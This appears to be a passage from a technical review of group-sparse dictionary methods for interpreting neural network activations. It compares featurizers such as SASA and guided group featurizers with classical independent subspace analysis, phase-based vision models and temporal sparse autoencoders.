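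Their remedy changes how the featurizer selects groups. It goes through the groups in order of norm and skips any group whose subspace overlaps the subspace of a group it has already selected. Two groups that share a feature can then no longer be active together, so each has to learn the whole feature. If their overlap passes a higher threshold, the group that has been selected more often permanently keeps its place. On the data with associated features, this raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

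They also trained featurizers on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Some groups responded to the colour, position, orientation or shape of synthetic images. But most features were spread over several groups, and they had to remove many groups at once to affect the features they chose. They describe these experiments only briefly and give no figures for how widely the features were spread.

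Grouped dictionaries can also fail in the opposite way, by merging separate features into one group. In GPT-2, one SASA group of six atoms responds to days, months, years and seasons. Another responds to the names of sports, championships and awards. Limiting the number of active groups encourages merging. Two one-dimensional features that often occur together take up two active groups if they are separate but only one if they share a group. Features that never occur together can also share a group, because the group only has to represent one of them at a time.

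Dalili and Mahdavi point out that days, months, years and seasons occupy distinct regions within their group, so a researcher can still tell them apart. That is a reasonable answer if the goal is to read the code, but it does not make the group one feature. If days and months vary along separate directions and rarely share a token, the group is a mixture under Engels and colleagues' definition and would have to be divided. Dalili and Mahdavi also fitted a projection that arranges this group's months in a circle, but this is weak evidence of a circular feature because the fit used the calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the ring of months within one group appeared without a fit to the calendar order.

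The results on artificial data are partial evidence that groups don't simply merge any features that occur together, since the Grassmannian featurizer recovered associated features as well as independent ones. But Jerpelea and Ananthram did find groups that combined up to three one-dimensional features, which they attribute to the groups being too large for such features.

Attempts to use groups of different sizes did not work, although such groups would seem to be the solution. When groups of one, two and three atoms were mixed, the larger groups had larger norms and were selected even for one-dimensional features. Dividing each norm by the square root of the group size favoured the small groups instead. A correct assignment of features to groups would have had a lower loss, but training did not reach it.

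SASA's penalty on unused dimensions has only partly worked. In an experiment with features of one to eight dimensions and groups of ten atoms, it reduced the average number of dimensions used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. The groups for eight-dimensional features still used 7.9 dimensions.

### Guiding groups with labelled objects

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, start from the same problem, that grouping atoms does not ensure that a concept ends up in one group. They use photographs in which people have marked the outline of each object. For each category, such as doughnuts, they collect the DINOv3 activations of the marked patches and use the strongest directions in those activations as the starting atoms of one group.

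After a period of ordinary training, two terms are added to the reconstruction error. The first trains a chosen group to reproduce the difference between an object's activations and those of the rest of the picture. The second pushes the group's norm up on the object and down elsewhere. The object outlines are needed only for training.

With 4,096 groups, one guided group reproduced 42.8% of the difference between object and surroundings, compared with 21.4% for an unguided group. Guided groups also located objects better, with an average precision of 74.8% compared with 51.7%, but variance explained fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Most of the improvement in localization came from the starting atoms, while most of the gain in reproducing the difference came from the added loss terms.

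To test whether groups have consistent meanings, Chang and Krutsylo trained dictionaries of 75 groups and showed AI reviewers pairs of image regions to which a group responded most strongly. The reviewers found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of pairs for guided groups and 59.9% for unguided ones. SLiCS, a rival method that learns one set of atoms for each labelled category, scored 83.4%. The low score for unguided groups may be partly due to the dictionary's small size, since 75 groups have to cover everything in the photographs. The dictionaries of Fel and colleagues had at least 4,096.

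A method trained to collect objects in groups should do well on tests about objects, so Chang and Krutsylo withheld about half the categories from guidance and tested those. One guided group detected 66.1% of the image crops that contained a withheld object, compared with 57.2% for an unguided group, with false alarms on about 5% of the crops that did not contain one. Guidance therefore also improved detection of categories it did not include, though by much less than for those it did.

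The results do not show that unguided groups had split single features. A category such as "dog" includes fur, ears, shapes and typical surroundings, and a good dictionary might represent these separately. Guidance puts the features of what people call one object into one group. This is useful for finding objects, but that is a different goal from discovering how the network divides its own features.

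### Who ran the tests

The people who designed the methods produced most of these results, and they also chose the settings and the competing methods. In the GPT-2 comparison, SASA had normalized inputs and a gradual start to training, while the SAEs had neither. This imbalance may have affected absorption, but the SAEs still reconstructed better. Dalili and Mahdavi published the measures on which SASA did worse, and they released their code, as did Fel and colleagues.

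Jerpelea and Ananthram independently confirmed the advantage over SAEs on planted features, but they also found the splitting. They tested only one of the three featurizers, and their figures come from artificial data.

Fel and colleagues suspect that groups applied directly to language or video would fit the data poorly, much as single directions fit manifolds poorly. But SASA's results on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B suggest that groups can be useful for language. Measuring description length on a language model would be a more demanding test, because it would weigh the bits SASA saves by naming groups instead of atoms against its larger reconstruction error.

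## How closely do the image models and the network methods correspond?

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) and the group-sparse dictionaries for network activations both favour representations with few active groups. For the group lasso featurizer, this preference has the same mathematical form as in ISA, although the two methods learn atoms and compute coefficients differently.

### From the ISA density to the group lasso

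If $z_g$ is the vector of coefficients in group $g$, the log density that Hyvärinen and Hoyer assume is

$$\log p(z) = -a \sum_g |z_g| + \text{constant}.$$

Now suppose that a data point $x$ is the sum of the groups' contributions plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable coefficients minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big|^2 + a \sum_g |z_g|.$$

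Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ leaves the minimum where it was and gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big|x - \sum_g D_g z_g\Big|^2 + \lambda \sum_g |z_g|, \qquad \lambda = a\sigma^2.$$

This is the group lasso, and the featurizer of Fel and colleagues has the same two terms, apart from the factor of one half, which only rescales $\lambda$. For pairs of coefficients with unit variance, $a$ is $\sqrt{3}$, so noise with a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.17.

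ISA is the limit in which the noise vanishes and the filters are invertible. The density then only determines which filters fit best, whereas in an overcomplete dictionary the penalty also helps determine the coefficients.

The correspondence is looser for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, which keep the $k$ largest groups and put no penalty on their norms. If a Grassmannian featurizer has exactly as many atoms as dimensions, all perpendicular, the squared group norms add up to the squared length of the data point, as in ISA. The reconstruction error is then the sum of the squared norms of the dropped groups. Suppose one dictionary gives a data point of length 1 the group norms 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, while another gives it 0.9 and three norms of about 0.25. The first dictionary is better under ISA's criterion, because its norms add up to 1.40 rather than about 1.65. The second is better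 for a featurizer that keeps one group, because its error is 0.19 rather than 0.36. Both criteria favor concentrating energy in a few groups, but they can lead to different learned groups.

### Different data, different training

The table compares the methods on the points where they differ most.

| | ISA | Complex-valued sparse coding | Block-sparse featurizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whitened image patches | Whitened film frames | Network activations |
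| Atoms | As many as dimensions | Twice as many | Many times as many |
| Coefficients | Exact, in one linear step | Repeated search | One encoder pass, then selection |
| Training objective | Likelihood | Error plus penalties on amplitudes | Error, with a group penalty in one version |
| What people read | Group norm | Amplitude and phase | Group norm and position |
| Order of the data | Ignored | Used | Ignored |

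Whitening affects what counts as a good dictionary, because it gives faint, fine patterns as much weight as strong, coarse ones. The network objectives don't require whitening, and without it squared error gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. A featurizer could then miss a feature that the network uses but that barely changes the activation, because leaving it out adds little error.

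The number of groups differs even more. ISA's 40 groups in 160 dimensions were perpendicular. Fel and colleagues fitted 4,096 or more groups in 768 dimensions, so their groups have to overlap and can interfere with one another.

The training objectives become less exact from one method to the next. ISA can compute its likelihood directly. Olshausen and colleagues explain that adjusting the atoms using the best coefficients for each image only approximates maximizing the likelihood. Block-sparse featurizers also replace the search for the best coefficients with a trained encoder, and most are trained on reconstruction error alone.

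Fel and colleagues compare dictionaries by description length, which partly replaces the likelihood used in the image models. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit something with probability $p$, so minimising description length is closely related to maximising likelihood. Groups scored better than single directions on both measures, but ISA's likelihood was highest with groups of 32, while the description length was shortest with groups of two to four.

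Fel and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions they measured per group lies within the range used in classical subspace models. This is weak support for a correspondence, because the vision researchers who developed those models chose their group sizes by hand.

### Keeping the position inside a group

In the energy model, a complex cell outputs a norm and discards the position of the edge. Fel and colleagues present this as the main difference between the vision models and their own method, which keeps and reads the position. They add that position must matter to perception, since people can judge some quantities more finely than the spacing of their visual detectors. The brain must therefore recover these quantities from the graded activity of many cells.

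The contrast is accurate for the energy model but less so for ISA, whose coefficients still contain the position. In a fitted model, the direction of a group's coefficient vector gives the position, so the same group can be used as an invariant detector or to measure position.

In their review of related work, Fel and colleagues wrongly include Cadieu and Olshausen's 2012 model of complex-valued sparse coding among the models that pool the position away. That model keeps a phase for every atom, and its second layer learns motion from changes in phase. Block-sparse featurizers are closer to this model than to the complex cells that Fel and colleagues compare them to.

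### Is the position of a month a phase?

In film, phase is useful because a given shift of the image changes the phase by the same angle, whatever the starting point. Months on an evenly spaced ring would have this property too, since "two months later" is a turn of 60 degrees from any month. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B encodes the day of the week in an angle, which also supports the comparison. Phase is therefore a reasonable name for position on such a ring.

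Image features and calendar features differ in two important ways. First, an edge can have any phase, and photographs contain all phases about equally often, but the names of the months mark only twelve points on a ring. A network need not space those points evenly. Second, shifting an image changes the phases of many atoms at once, each in proportion to its spatial frequency, and a second layer can use this shared pattern to recognize motion. Time could in principle play the same role for calendar features. Advancing the date by one day would move the position on a weekday ring by about 51 degrees and on a time-of-year ring by about 1 degree. No one seems to have tested whether positions on a language model's rings change together in this way.

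The curve group in InceptionV1 has a pattern much like that of a moving image. When a curve turns by 10 degrees, its first harmonic turns by 10 degrees, its second by 20 and its third by 30. In a footnote, Fel and colleagues compare this code with the energy model, which also represents a periodic quantity with a few waves. Unlike the curve group, though, the energy model discards that quantity. The word "phase" also fits the curve group imperfectly, because the group's three angles all come from a single orientation. A dictionary of complex atoms would need three atoms for this one feature and would treat their phases as unrelated.

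For larger groups, the natural replacement for phase is a direction. Any coefficient vector can be written as $z_g = r\,u$, where $r$ is its length and $u$, a vector of length 1, is its direction. In a group of two, $u$ is a point on a circle and can be described by one angle, while in a group of three it is a point on a sphere and needs two.

Length and direction separate strength from position only if all positions lie at the same distance from the origin. This is often false. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes colours in Llama-3.1-8B as lying on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Take a simple bowl whose points are $(\rho\cos h, \rho\sin h, \rho^2)$, with $h$ as the angle around it. Its group norm is

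$$\rho\sqrt{1+\rho^2},$$

which is 0.56 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\rho = 1$, although a colour at either place is fully present. A small norm could therefore mean that the feature is weak or that its value lies near the bottom of the bowl. The group in DINOv3 whose norm followed the amount of sunlight on an object has the same ambiguity, because there the norm gives the value of a feature rather than its presence.

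### Amplitude and phase in network activations

As of October 2026, no published featurizer seems to represent network activations explicitly by amplitude and phase, although a method that describes them in other terms would be easy to overlook. Fel and colleagues trained some featurizers with groups of two, and a researcher could convert each pair of coefficients to an amplitude and a phase without retraining. But nobody appears to have used these phases, for instance by training a second layer to learn how they change together from one word to the next.

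The closest work studies phase without learning a dictionary. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) separates magnitude from phase inside image classifiers with four architectures. Replacing the magnitudes with generic ones preserved accuracy, while randomizing the phases reduced it to chance. Part of the analysis uses the phases of spatial frequencies across a layer. Another part uses the signs of individual channels, whose link to shape the paper calls only a loose analogy. These phases come from a fixed transform rather than from learned pairs of atoms, so the result doesn't show that an individual concept has an amplitude and a phase. The paper suggests building networks around an explicit phase code as a next step.

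Grammar may provide a more direct example. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent grammatical relations in polar coordinates, which encode both whether two words are related and the type of relation. Those two quantities resemble an amplitude and a phase. But the finding is about how a model arranges its activations, not about a dictionary that learns such pairs without labels.

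### Smoothness in film and in text

Cadieu and Olshausen's film model penalizes changes in amplitude from one frame to the next and lets the phase vary freely. Several recent methods make similar assumptions about tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model processes in order.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) ignores this order. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that its objective amounts to assuming that the codes of successive tokens are independent:

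$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t} P(z_t).$$

ISA also treats successive patches as independent, which was sound because Hyvärinen and Hoyer took their patches from random places. The assumption fits text poorly. In the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. The activations also needed more dimensions as a text went on, while an SAE typically allows the same number of active latents throughout.

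Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, encourage part of the code to stay steady. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level features, such as the topic of a passage. If $h_t$ is the code of these latents at token $t$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between two codes, the main part of the added loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp s(h_t, h_{t-1})}{\sum_j \exp s(h_t, h^{(j)}_{t-1})},$$

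where $j$ runs over all the texts in the training batch, including the one that contains token $t$. The loss falls when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and when tokens from different texts have different ones. The second condition prevents a useless solution in which the code never changes.

Smoothness here is measured by each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over the active latents, so a lower score means a smoother code. In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE's high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE, but its remaining latents scored 0.15, compared with 0.12. Over the whole dictionary it scored 0.13, the same as an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The loss therefore seems to have separated steady features from changeable ones without making the code smoother overall. This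 separation is still useful, because the steady latents were better for identifying the subject of a text, and the variance explained was nearly unchanged at 75%.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried a plain penalty on the squared change in the code, $|h_t - h_{t-1}|^2$, much like the smoothness term for film. In the small model Pythia-160m, it gave worse results than the loss above. The smoothness score rose by 0.07, accuracy at identifying a question's subject fell by 7 percentage points, and accuracy at identifying which question a token came from fell by 10.

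This is not a fair test of the film model's idea, because the penalty applies to individual latents instead of group norms. If a group of two latents represented the day of the week in a diary, its norm could stay constant while its angle changed from Monday to Tuesday, and a penalty on the norm would not discourage this change. If each day has its own latent, one latent switches off and another switches on, and a penalty on individual latents discourages both changes. The contrastive loss has the same drawback. A closer equivalent of the film model would group the latents and apply a smoothness penalty only to the group norms.

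In another approach, Temporal Feature Analysis, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a part predictable from the earlier tokens and a sparse part that is new. They cite work by Olshausen and Cadieu and by Hyvärinen and colleagues as earlier examples of separating what stays constant in a signal from what changes.

The split was tested by dividing the activations of Gemma 2 2B into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and comparing each part with the codes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

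| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |

Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. The predictable codes also followed the structure of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, while the SAE codes reflected the misleading first reading.

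The resemblance to amplitude and phase is limited, because Temporal Feature Analysis adds a slow part to a fast one, whereas the film model multiplies them. In the film model, a coefficient is $u(t) = A(t)\cos p(t)$. If the amplitude is constant and the phase advances steadily, $u$ averages zero over each full cycle and has no slow part. A split by frequency would class the whole feature as fast, although its amplitude never changes. An additive split suits a topic that persists while individual words change, but it can't show that a moving feature is still the same feature.

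Newer methods rely on averaging, which makes smoothness harder to interpret. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale and accumulates its activations over tokens. The slow features look smooth only after this accumulation, and their activations at single tokens are rougher than the baseline's. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average activation of a whole span of text, which discards the order within the span. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which proposes SAEs for longer chunks of text, notes that temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce each token's activation.

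Assuming smoothness is also better justified for film than for text. Objects usually move only a little between frames, so both their presence and their position change gradually. The topic of a text tends to persist, but many different words can come next, so a feature's position can jump between words.

### Grounds for believing the features

Researchers working on images had two kinds of outside evidence. They knew the transformations, so they could shift an edge by 1 pixel and calculate how much the phase should change. They also had recordings from real cells, which had not been used to fit the models.

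A network dictionary has no equivalent of those cells, because its training data come from the same network that the researcher wants to understand. There is also no agreed list of true features to compare it with. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that, outside artificial data, they can assess only indirectly whether features have been recovered. For vision networks, researchers can still use known transformations, as they did with the rotated curves and the moving sun. For language, they can replace one month with another, but few changes in meaning are as easy to measure as a shift in pixels.

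An advantage of networks is that researchers can change an activation and observe the result. Fel and colleagues did this with SDXL, a network that generates images from text. They prompted it for a picture of a pretzel, held one group of 16 coefficients at a chosen value, and ran the network for four steps. Different values produced different kinds of pretzel. For groups related to hats, men and coffee, they fitted a Kohonen self-organizing map to each group's contributions and generated an image for each point on the map. Neighbouring points gave similar images.

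The experiment shows that position within a group affects the output. Comparing an image model with recorded cells could not show this. The experiment is less convincing evidence that the group is the network's own unit. Fel and colleagues argue that moving within a group's densely populated regions keeps the images realistic, but they call this evident from their assumptions and do not measure it. Changing 16 coefficients together could also alter several features at once.

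### One principle or only a penalty?

Fel and colleagues describe block sparsity as the modern, learned form of the classical idea in visual neuroscience that a coordinated group of neurons represents a visual feature. They call the complex cell the natural neural analogue of a group. They also compare their groups with columns in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. Cells in one column share an object feature but differ along an internal dimension.

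Fel and colleagues make more modest claims about the origins of their method than these comparisons suggest. They name two sources. The statistical literature on structured sparsity provides the group lasso, the shrinkage rule and the theory of recovering groups, and they say that their featurizer rests on its principle. The older work on vision provides a precedent for treating a subspace as one feature. The comparison with the inferotemporal cortex is only an analogy, since the experiments on DINOv3 include no recordings from neurons.

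One could conclude that the two fields share little more than a penalty on group norms, and two of the three block-sparse featurizers don't use one. ISA modeled natural images and, through them, the cortex, whereas the network methods decompose the representations of a network that has already been trained.

The image models and the network methods share a hypothesis about data as well as a sparse penalty. Both assume that each data point contains a few features and that each feature can take any position within its own subspace. They therefore predict that group norms are mostly near zero and that the penalty should not favour one position over another, and either prediction could be false.

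The hypothesis fits edges better than it fits network features. A quadrature pair fills its plane, but Fel and colleagues found that the contributions of their SDXL groups follow a curved surface inside the subspace. The two fields share a principle for deciding which features are present, but network features also require a description of the shape inside each group, which the image models mostly did not need.
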